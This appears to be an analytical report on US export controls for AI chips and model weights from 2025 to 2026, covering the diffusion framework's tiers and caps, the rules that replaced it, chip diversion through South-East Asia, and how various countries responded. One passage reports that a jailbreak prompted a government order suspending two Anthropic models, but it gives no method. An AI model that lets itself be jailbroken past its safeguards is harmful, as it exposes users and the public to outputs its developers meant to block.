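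**The country allocation** was 790 million TPP for every Tier 2 country, including both India, with more than 1.4 billion people, and Malta, with about half a million. BIS would presume in favour of approving licences until a country reached its limit, and would then refuse them. Each application had to include a real purchase order, and the licence would generally last one year, which discouraged companies from reserving chips they did not yet need. BIS set no priorities among buyers within a country, so one large order could use up most of the country's allocation.

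**The higher allocation** was the only improvement the rule offered governments. BIS could raise a country's limit by up to 100 per cent if its government committed to protecting chips in a way "consistent with U.S. national security interests". BIS did not publish a model agreement or say what commitments would be enough. The Commerce and State Departments would lead the talks, and a company could prompt them by naming suitable officials of its own government in a licence application.

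BIS reserved a paragraph of the regulations for listing countries that had given such assurances, but published it with only a heading. The list was still empty in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulation checked on 28 July 2025. No country, then, ever completed the only form of advancement on offer. The empty list is not evidence that BIS rejected anyone, because the US government had stopped enforcing the framework by then. Even a country that gave the assurances would have stayed in Tier 2, with a larger cap.

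**National validated end users** were companies that BIS had approved to run data centres in a particular country. Each had its own limit, separate from the country's, and a country could have any number of them, so the total number of chips in a country could exceed its national cap. With three approved companies, a Tier 2 country could have held almost a million H100s by 2027.

**Universal validated end users** were companies based in Tier 1, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One approval let them build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, but an American company had to keep at least 50 per cent of its computing power in the United States and at least 75 per cent in Tier 1 as a whole, with no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside Tier 1. Companies from other Tier 1 countries faced only the 75 and 7 per cent limits.

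An American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 of them in Tier 2 countries, including 70,000 in Malaysia. Those 70,000 would have exceeded Malaysia's entire country allocation, but they would not have counted against it. Malaysia would have hosted plenty of computing power, but the company would have owned it.

According to Harithas, the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity and Tier 1 more than three quarters, so the percentages largely preserved the existing distribution. They could still hurt a company that planned to invest heavily in one country. He thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably put the company over the 7 per cent limit.

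### What 790 million TPP would buy

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,830. The allocation of 790 million TPP therefore equals about 49,900 H100s. Harithas calculates 49,901 and estimates their cost at $1.25 billion. He calls this more than double what OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, which was about 25,000 of the older A100 chips. Measured in TPP, the allocation was about six times as much, because an A100 has a TPP of only about 5,000.

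He then repeats the division for newer chips. The last row below assumes that performance keeps doubling every 1.9 years, Epoch AI's estimate of the past trend.

| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Number within the allocation |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,830 | 49,901 |
| B200 | 35,900 | 21,987 |
| GB300 | 59,900 | 13,192 |
| Projected chip of 2027 | 124,000 | 6,373 |

Harithas concludes that a cap that looks generous becomes more restrictive with each generation of chips. He is right, but the falling number of chips does not prove it. By the rule's measure, 13,192 GB300s can do as much arithmetic as 49,901 H100s, so a country that filled its allocation with the newer chips would have lost no computing power in absolute terms and would have had fewer machines to house.

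The cap became more restrictive because computing power was growing elsewhere. Better chips let the leading companies build much larger clusters for the same money, and users come to expect models that need them. BIS expected this growth and set the limit for national validated end users to match clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" those needed for the most advanced models. That limit rose eightfold, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027, while the country allocation stayed at 790 million.

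At the beginning of 2025, the allocation for a whole country was about a quarter larger than a single cluster one year behind the frontier. By 2027, it would have been less than a sixth the size of such a cluster. BIS chose both sets of numbers, so it must have known that an unchanged allocation would leave a country further behind each year. It presented the difference as a way to encourage companies to seek approval.

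Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward the limit, and chips that failed or left the country stopped counting, so a country could replace them. BIS promised to review the allocations each year for the period after 2027, but gave no figures.

### The control on model weights

The framework also controlled trained models for the first time. A company needed a licence to send a model's unpublished weights to any country if training had used at least 10^26 operations. BIS chose this measure because more computation generally produces a more capable model, and it chose the 10^26 threshold because weaker models were already on servers around the world. It expected the next generation to be considerably more dangerous.

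The rule included a method for counting training operations. In its simplest example, training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token (a word fragment that language models process). Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold.

Here too, an exception let a company based in Tier 1 hold the weights at home or in its own facilities in a Tier 2 country if it met strict security rules. By default, BIS would refuse a licence to a company based in Tier 2. BIS reasoned that a thief needs to succeed only once, because anyone can copy a stolen file and send it across the world immediately.

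The control also applied to foreign models. If a French company trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in France, the weights would be subject to American law, and the company would need American permission to give them to a Brazilian company. It could still let Brazilians use the model over the internet, because the framework did not newly restrict such access. Tier 2 countries could thus use the best models, but their companies could not hold the models themselves.

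BIS exempted all published weights. It judged that open models were less capable than the best closed ones and that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open model, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. As Harithas notes, the exemption for published weights gave companies in Tier 2 a reason to publish their models, since publication removed the weights from American control. The rule could therefore have made some powerful weights public, although it was meant to restrict access to them.

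The country allocation alone would not have stopped a Tier 2 country from reaching the threshold. On a rough calculation, 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would perform 10^26 operations in about two months. For larger clusters, BIS attached a separate condition to validated end users, which forbade them to train a model that reached the threshold outside Tier 1 without BIS's permission.

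### A Malaysian company applies

Harithas expected Malaysia to lose more than any other country, because its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. Suppose a Malaysian company wants to install 75,000 H100s in a new data centre during 2025. The small-order exception lets it buy 1,700 a year. It cannot get the rest through ordinary licences, because the allocation for all of Malaysia is 50,000. So it applies to become a national validated end user.

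The owner of the chips applies, and any other company that will operate them needs its own approval. The applicant lists its current and likely customers and describes any business with the governments or armed forces of Tier 3 countries. It also explains how it can prove that the chips are still in Malaysia, for example by measuring how long signals take to travel between them and a secure server nearby.

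It must then meet many conditions, some of them ordinary security measures. Server rooms cannot have windows, and guards must patrol day and night unless the site has an alarm system with a fifteen-minute response. The data centre must meet the US government's standard for its own sensitive cloud services, and an assessor accredited under the American programme must confirm this every year.

The company must also show that it no longer depends on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and certain networking equipment. Harithas observes that many Tier 2 countries had built Chinese equipment into their networks because it was cheap, so replacing it would be expensive and technically difficult. The company must follow American restrictions on investing in Chinese technology as if it were American, and report most Chinese shareholdings and loans. It cannot give unescorted access to anyone who has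 worked for the government, army or intelligence service of a Tier 3 country. It must have a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so, and ensure that nobody uses the chips for unlawful surveillance or censorship.

The rule is inconsistent about the Malaysian government's role. Under one provision, the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a company. Under another, a company from Tier 2 is eligible only if its government has an arrangement with the United States, and it may lose its status if either government ends the arrangement. On the stricter reading, a company that met every other condition could still be refused or lose its status because of a diplomatic dispute.

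The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then review the application. An American cloud company seeking universal status could expect an answer within 30 days of submitting a complete application, and BIS promised to add no requirements beyond the published ones. BIS set no deadline for answering the Malaysian company and kept the right to impose extra conditions based on the risks of its location. Harithas argues that this difference could have decided who ran the data centre, because a company that had borrowed heavily to build it would owe payments while it waited and might lease the space to an American company that already had approval.

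If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves the Malaysian company in the third quarter of 2025, the company's limit is 1.266 billion TPP, or about 80,000 H100s, which is enough for the project. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), any chips the company had bought under ordinary licences counted against Malaysia's allocation, but new ones count only against the company's own limit. The company must send BIS an inventory and a list of its customers twice a year and let BIS inspect its records, on site if BIS asks. A second data centre in Indonesia would require a separate approval.

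The company would still need BIS's permission to train a model above 10^26 operations in its own data centre, and an approved Tier 1 company would also need permission to rent it the capacity to do so elsewhere. An American company with a data centre nearby would face the same restriction at that site, but it could train the model in the United States.

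## What has governed access to chips and models since May 2025

The United States stopped enforcing the AI diffusion framework two days before companies had to comply with it, but did not repeal it for another eighteen months. During that time, officials eased the limits on chips for China, drafted and then dropped a worldwide replacement for the framework, and barred every foreigner from two of the most capable AI models for almost three weeks. These measures sorted buyers in quite different ways.

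| Date | Measure | Legal effect | Sorted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the framework | Framework stays in the regulations | Country, under the rules from before 2025 |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some chips for China and Macau | Took effect at once | Country, headquarters and the chip's performance |
| 13 March 2026 | Withdrawal of a draft worldwide rule | None | Size of purchase |
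| 12 June 2026 | Order to Anthropic about two models | Lasted until 1 July | Nationality of the user |
| 19 November 2026 | Interim final rule on chips and data centres | Took effect at once; repealed most of the framework | Country and headquarters, with one exemption by use |

### Eighteen months without enforcement

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that BIS would rescind the framework, replace it later and tell its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The department argued that the framework would have stifled American innovation. According to Kharon, a company that researches trade risks, it also argued that the framework would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The US government thus accepted the ranked countries' complaint, but it did not promise to stop ranking them.

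BIS also warned that anyone using certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, risked breaking American export controls. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the penalties could include prison and the loss of export privileges. So a Malaysian company that could not get enough Nvidia chips took a legal risk if it bought Huawei's instead.

An American agency normally has to issue a new regulation to repeal an old one, but Commerce had issued only a press release. The release's web version said the department had "announced" a rescission, while its PDF said it had "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to decide what the announcement amounted to. Pillsbury, another law firm, dates her request to November 2025.

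On 12 May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the framework "remains legally in effect" until Commerce finished rescinding it, and that Commerce had not taken the necessary steps. It also found that Commerce's refusal to enforce the framework was itself a rule, because it applied to all exporters, had future effect and changed what they had to do.

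That finding mattered because the Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule takes effect. Congress then has 60 days in which it can reject the rule by a fast procedure. Commerce had sent nothing. It argued that the announcement only began a longer process and told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that the decision was final because Commerce had named no further step at which it might reconsider the instruction to its staff. GAO seems right, since an exporter who read the press release would have stopped preparing to comply, as Commerce plainly wanted.

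The decision changed little in practice, since GAO could not make Commerce enforce anything. Exporters still needed licences for the countries that BIS had covered before 2025, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Elsewhere, Pillsbury wrote, companies had to judge the risk themselves. A Polish company could buy more chips in June 2026 than the framework allowed for all of Poland, but only by relying on an announcement that officials could easily withdraw. Morrison Foerster's lawyers added that it was unclear whether the parts of the framework that restated older guidance still applied.

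The rule of 19 November 2026 removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country allocations and the classification that had subjected model weights to export controls. Poland, India and Switzerland, all in Tier 2 under the framework, now face no general licence requirement for advanced chips.

### Chips for China

In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for China, but only for chips below two performance limits. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

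These limits allowed AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. They excluded the B200 and everything newer, so China could apply for chips roughly one generation old.

The seller had to certify a good deal before BIS would consider an application:

- American customers could get all the chips they had ordered without delay, and the sale would not take factory capacity away from chips for them.
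- Total shipments of that chip to China and Macau would not exceed 50 per cent of the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s at home, it could send at most 200,000.
- The buyer would screen its own customers so that nobody on an American blacklist could use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States would test a sample from each shipment there.

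The seller also had to list remote users connected to China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

BIS said the change would secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, and the conditions would keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. Most of the conditions concern American supply. The Chinese buyer could influence only its own security procedures, and the Chinese government could do nothing to raise the limits. President Trump had said in December 2025 that the United States would take 25 per cent of the revenue from H200 sales to China, which gave it a financial reason to allow them.

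Oddly, the rule let a Chinese company seek case-by-case review of chips for a data centre in Shanghai, but BIS kept a presumption of denial if the same company wanted the same chips for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. BIS also kept that presumption for chips sent to China from anywhere other than the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan had to be sent to the United States for testing before it could go to Shanghai.

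Critics doubted that the conditions would work. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argued that BIS would struggle to find out who used the chips in China, and that large sales would help both China's armed forces and its AI companies. The certificates are indeed much stronger evidence of what happens before export than after it, because a laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200 but cannot tell who will be using it a year later.

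### The draft that ranked purchases by size

BIS meanwhile worked on a replacement for the framework. Bloomberg reported on a draft on 5 March 2026, and Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reconstructs its contents from that report and others. The draft sorted purchases by the number of chips, using Nvidia's GB300 as the unit.

| Size of purchase | Rough equivalent in H100s | What the buyer would have faced |
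|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 GB300s | 3,800 | A lighter review |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | 3,800 to 757,000 | Approval from the US government before the seller could seek a licence |
| More than 200,000, for one company | More than 757,000 | Security assurances from the host government, and "matching investment" in American AI |

The conversions use the chips' total processing performance (TPP). The thresholds were generous by the framework's standards, since the top one was about fifteen times what a whole Tier 2 country could have imported through 2027.

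Under this draft, a British buyer would have faced the same thresholds as a Brazilian one. Fudan's example is Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. As a Tier 1 company, Nscale had faced no cap at home under the framework. Close allies therefore stood to lose more from the draft than most other countries.

The draft was in this sense more equal than the framework, but it also made the conditions of access more explicit. For a very large data centre, the government that wanted it would have had to give Washington security promises, and the buyer would have had to invest in American industry. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help prevent diversion, but he objected that such broad licence requirements looked more like leverage over allies than a security measure. The investment condition supports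 his objection, because investing in the United States does nothing to keep chips in a foreign data centre from reaching China.

Fudan's article suggests that data centres in Europe and South-East Asia would have become American "enclaves", open to inspection by US officials. This overstates the loss, since the host country's courts and police would have kept their authority over the building and everyone in it. But the operator would have had to tell the US government who its customers were and what the data centre was for, and if it refused, it would probably have got no chips.

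Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 per cent on the day Bloomberg reported on the draft. A White House official told Axios that the text did not reflect what the president had said about export controls, and another called it a very early set of ideas. On 13 March the White House budget office, which reviews major rules, listed the draft as withdrawn and gave no explanation.

Three days later the Commerce Department opened an export promotion programme, inviting groups of American companies to propose complete packages of chips, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the groups in consultation with other departments. The programme selects sellers, and a foreign government can then accept or decline a package that American officials have already approved.

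### The rule of November 2026

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule that finally replaced the framework. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. The rule took effect without advance public comment, which American law permits for export controls, but BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

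The rule restored the licence requirements that had existed before the framework and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it described as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This put the five countries in a worse position than other former Tier 2 countries, such as Poland and India.

In these five countries, companies headquartered in the United States and subsidiaries with an American parent can receive chips without a licence, subject to monthly reports. If Microsoft, a Malaysian company and a Japanese company each built a data centre in Johor, only Microsoft's supplier could deliver the chips without a licence. The new exemption leaves out companies from Japan and other close allies, which the framework had offered much the same route as American companies.

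The security argument for the exemption is that the US government can fine an American company, question its executives and inspect its records without another state's help. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local competitors.

### Renting chips to Chinese customers

The rule's other main part deals with companies that use chips without buying them. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there over the internet, without the chips entering China. This was generally lawful. A guide by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains that BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

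BIS left most of that position in place and controlled the chips instead. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so the rule covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm.

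The threshold for significant computing power is a combined TPP of 12,000,000. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

The same threshold equals about 200 GB300s, which would fit in three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. It is less than half of what the framework would have let each buyer outside Tier 3 import per year without a licence.

This is a low threshold for the rule's stated aim, which *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes as making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that the framework had used to mark the most capable models. A customer just above the threshold is more likely to be running an ordinary business service or training a small model. BIS may have chosen a low figure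 to stop companies from assembling a large cluster from many small contracts, though another provision already deals with that.

Under that provision, an operator must add together the computing power of data centres that share resources and balance work between them. If an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Singapore, and the two sites work as one, the total is about 15.8 million TPP and the supplier needs a licence. If the sites are separate, each is below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

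The control still applies after the sale. If an operator buys chips for Thai customers and later wants to rent a thousand of them to a Chinese company, the rule covers that rental, even if the operator was not the chips' first buyer. A foreign manufacturer also cannot avoid the rule by building a few American chips into a larger machine, as it sometimes can under other export controls.

The rule makes an exception for recommendation systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. A Chinese online shop can use a large cluster in Singapore to recommend shoes, but its supplier may need a licence if the shop uses the same cluster to train a language model. This exception is the only part of the rule that clearly depends on what the customer does with the chips, and it may be hard to enforce because the same hardware can run both.

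Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about whether some of these earlier arrangements were legal contestable, and an operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions has good reason to agree.

BIS also tightened the rules for chip factories. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is meant for AI data centres, and is therefore controlled, unless it can show otherwise. It has fewer ways to show this if the chip's designer has not been approved, and these depend partly on where the designer or its parent company is based. A start-up in Singapore that designs its own chip may therefore find it harder to get the chip made in Taiwan.

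Commerce also said that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that its responses could include import restrictions and new licence requirements. A country can therefore lose access because of what companies on its territory do, if US officials think the country's government should have stopped them.

### The evidence of diversion

The best public evidence for the five-country list comes from trade statistics. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears as Taiwanese in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

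That gap shows that many servers reach China through other countries, but not that they contain restricted chips, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. The article therefore looks at price. The servers recorded for Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. The article puts the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. It also estimates, from data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 with its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million chips.

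The price evidence is hard to dismiss for Indonesia and Malaysia, but it does not by itself justify including Brazil, which is on the other side of the world and not part of the calculation. The authors also believe that the largest source of chips re-exported to China is the United States itself. If they are right, a list of risky foreign countries cannot stop much of the trade, and the special treatment of five of them needs a better reason than the total amount of smuggling.

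The most prominent case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of about $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and told reporters in 2025 that it complied with the law, including American export controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had inspected Megaspeed's sites and found no sign that chips had been diverted.

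If Megaspeed shipped restricted chips to China without a licence, it broke rules that had existed for years. But if it kept them in South-East Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, it did something that BIS had treated as lawful until November 2026. News reports often call both diversion, and the difference will matter less under the new rule.

The case also affected the rule's timing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026 after admitting to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and BIS issued the rule within days. Huang soon returned, but The Star's *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026) reported on 28 November that congressional investigations were continuing. Treasury and the National Security Council could hardly have drafted 132 pages in a few days, so the scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its contents.

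The rule requires a licence and does not ban sales, but its effects went further. By 4 December, according to reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia had told manufacturers to halt all shipments of AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Banks had suspended loans for related projects, and data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. A company that expects months of delay, or fears prosecution, may treat a licence requirement as a ban.

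One gap in the rule is that a Chinese company can still build or rent a data centre inside the United States and use it from China, since nothing is exported. Congress may address this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access directly instead of through the chips. The House of Representatives had passed the bill by 12 November (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*), and it was still pending in early December.

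### Access to models

The government's strongest intervention on models was a private letter from Commerce to Anthropic, an American AI developer, and was unrelated to the framework's control on weights. Anthropic received it on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, then the most capable public model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States".

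BIS uses letters of this kind to tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence. It does not have to publish them and has not published this one. Schneider (2026) reported in *Emergency Pod* that the apparent cause was a jailbreak (a method of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that Amazon's chief executive had raised with the administration.

The order depended on citizenship but made no distinction between allies and rivals. A Canadian in Toronto lost access along with a Russian in Moscow. In principle, an Indian engineer in San Francisco did too, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order may even have covered some Anthropic staff who worked on the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, until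 the government let it restore them on 1 July. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, warned other developers that they might now need to determine their users' nationality.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official whom Schneider interviewed, said there were probably ways to write such an order, but it was unclear how this one applied to people who only sent questions to the model. BIS had long held that using software on someone else's server was not an export as long as the user could not download it. The framework had kept that distinction.

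McGuire also pointed out that the administration was refusing to enforce the existing control on model weights while imposing a stricter one by letter. He called it "insane" that Canadians could not use American models while loopholes let the chips behind those models reach China. He thought advanced models needed regulation, but that companies should be able to learn the rules before they released a model.

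The government can still send another letter despite the November rule. A foreign company that builds its business on an American model has no published rule it can check to find out whether it will still have access next month.

Developers have also given access in stages, though more by organisation than by country. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. Schneider had some confidence that companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft would use the time well, but worried about organisations with less money and technical skill. A hospital in Peru could be just as exposed to an attack but would have been unlikely to get the model early.

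In ordinary times, developers' published lists of supported countries affect far more people. OpenAI and Anthropic both leave out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. American sanctions explain some of these omissions, but no general US rule stops a company from answering questions sent from China. OpenAI began blocking access to its API there in July 2024, and developers in Hong Kong lost access too.

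In September 2025, Anthropic added an ownership test and stopped serving any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions it does not serve, wherever the company operates. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to improve their own models. The test excludes a Singaporean company with a Chinese majority owner, but not a Chinese citizen working for a bank in London. It resembles the headquarters test in the US chip rules, but it is a commercial policy, and a customer that disagrees can complain only to Anthropic.

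A company in Shanghai or Johor that American developers will not serve can still turn to an open-weight model, provided it has the chips.

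## How countries have sought better access to AI

No government obtained the framework's higher cap. Governments that wanted more chips complained, made separate deals, tightened their own export controls or turned to technology the United States did not control. In each case, US officials alone decided how much these efforts counted.

### Protests against the framework

The European Commission objected on 13 January 2025, the day BIS issued the framework. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and should be able to buy chips without limits. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, complained publicly about his country's place in Tier 2, and Swiss officials raised Switzerland's place with the US government.

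The framework also divided the EU's single market. Hmaidi and Chang point out in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress* that a cloud company with customers in Austria, a Tier 2 country, would have had a reason to build its data centre in Germany. They thought the caps were high enough to make little difference at first, but that the United States had caused bad feeling among many European governments by imposing them unilaterally.

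Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that India and Israel, which it calls natural allies of the Trump administration, also complained about the rule. India had a diplomatic argument as well, because in February 2025 it had agreed with the United States on a plan to build AI infrastructure faster. Bean, in *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, considers that plan totally at odds with the rule.

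None of these governments had to change its laws to get relief. Their complaints probably helped, since the Commerce Department gave the downgrading of friendly countries as one reason for dropping the framework. But American companies also wanted it dropped, and Harithas notes that an Oracle executive had been attacking it in blog posts since December 2024. The relief covered every Tier 2 country, whether or not it had complained, except those that had already needed licences before 2025.

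### What the Gulf states offered

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were among those exceptions, so they still had to negotiate. The Biden administration had helped G42 get chips after the company broke with its Chinese partners, but the Carnegie Endowment reports that the administration failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirati government. The delays frustrated the Emiratis and Microsoft.

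Much larger deals followed President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Bean lists sales of Nvidia's latest chips to Humain, a Saudi AI company, and a $10 billion project between Humain and AMD. The UAE made a preliminary commitment to buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year through 2027, for data centres run by G42, Microsoft and Oracle. Reuters reported that G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies the rest.

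The White House said that the UAE had promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. The UAE had also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it was building at home. It had already announced that it would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion during the visit.

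Just before the visit, the Carnegie Endowment had urged Washington to make the Gulf states stop investing in China's AI and chip industries. It is unclear whether Washington did so. Bean wrote shortly afterwards that the limits on Chinese access were unknown, but that it was reasonable to assume there were some. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether either country has done what it agreed to do.

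American companies got chips first. Microsoft said it received licences in September 2025 to send the UAE the equivalent of 60,400 A100 chips, or roughly 19,000 H100s. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized sales of up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42 and Humain, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. The day before, the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had told Trump at the White House that Saudi investment would rise to almost $1 trillion.

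In H100s, each of these two authorizations comes to:

35,000 × 59,900 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 132,000

That is more than two and a half times what a whole Tier 2 country could have imported under ordinary licences through 2027. But under the framework's other route, an approved company could have held about 320,000 H100s by 2027, and Harithas had thought the UAE well placed to win that approval. The amount approved for G42 is also only about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that it was reportedly going to receive. Judging by the approvals announced in 2025, bargaining had not clearly got G42 more than the framework might have.

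These figures also cover approvals rather than deliveries, so they do not show how many chips were running in the Gulf by late 2026. Neither country changed category. The November 2026 rule restored the old licence requirements for both, so a future administration could refuse the next application without changing any regulation.

### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia tried to show that it could prevent diversion itself. On 14 July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or move them through the country (The Star, *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*, 2025). Anyone who knew or had reason to suspect that the chips would be misused had to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipment.

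Malaysia tightened export controls on US AI chips about a week after reports that Washington might restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand (Chee 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*). The Malaysian government probably hoped to make such restrictions unnecessary. It used an existing law on goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* describes this law as a "catch-all" for items not on the regular control list. Using it was quicker than amending the list, which the trade ministry was still reviewing.

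The rule applied to chips leaving Malaysia and relied heavily on exporters to declare them, which smugglers would not do. It did not create a register of chips entering the country or stop data centres in Johor from renting their chips to Chinese companies.

The Megaspeed scandal exposed these gaps. On 13 November 2026, three days before BIS announced its new rule, the trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, and was checking with customs whether their chips had left the country. Banks were already cutting back, and *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports banking executives' estimate that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres in Malaysia had stopped.

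After the announcement, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply and said the government would inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements. He also said he had seen no evidence of illegal re-exports by the data centres' tenants (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He wanted the Americans to provide names and shipping records if they had such evidence.

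Two weeks later he told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the American rules because "we don't even know who are importing these chips". AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that he had asked Washington for a list of the importers. His request was sensible, but it showed how little the government had learned from the permit rule in sixteen months. Washington may not have had a complete list either, since it had not required licences for most sales to Malaysia.

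Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on Malaysia's cooperation the same day. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as accepting an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He would not accept any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said he had told Trump this at a regional summit in Manila.

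Anwar's refusal is puzzling because the November rule restricts chips entering Malaysia and who may rent them, and reports of the rule mention no requirement to send Malaysian-made chips to the United States. He may have been describing a separate trade negotiation, or he may have misunderstood the rule. Either way, his refusal did not settle whether a Malaysian data centre could serve a Chinese customer.

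### Replies from Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore was already investigating Megaspeed when BIS put Singapore on the list. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to assist the country's investigations despite repeated requests. Singapore had also joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure supply chains for AI, in December 2025, but BIS still grouped it with countries that had signed no similar declaration.

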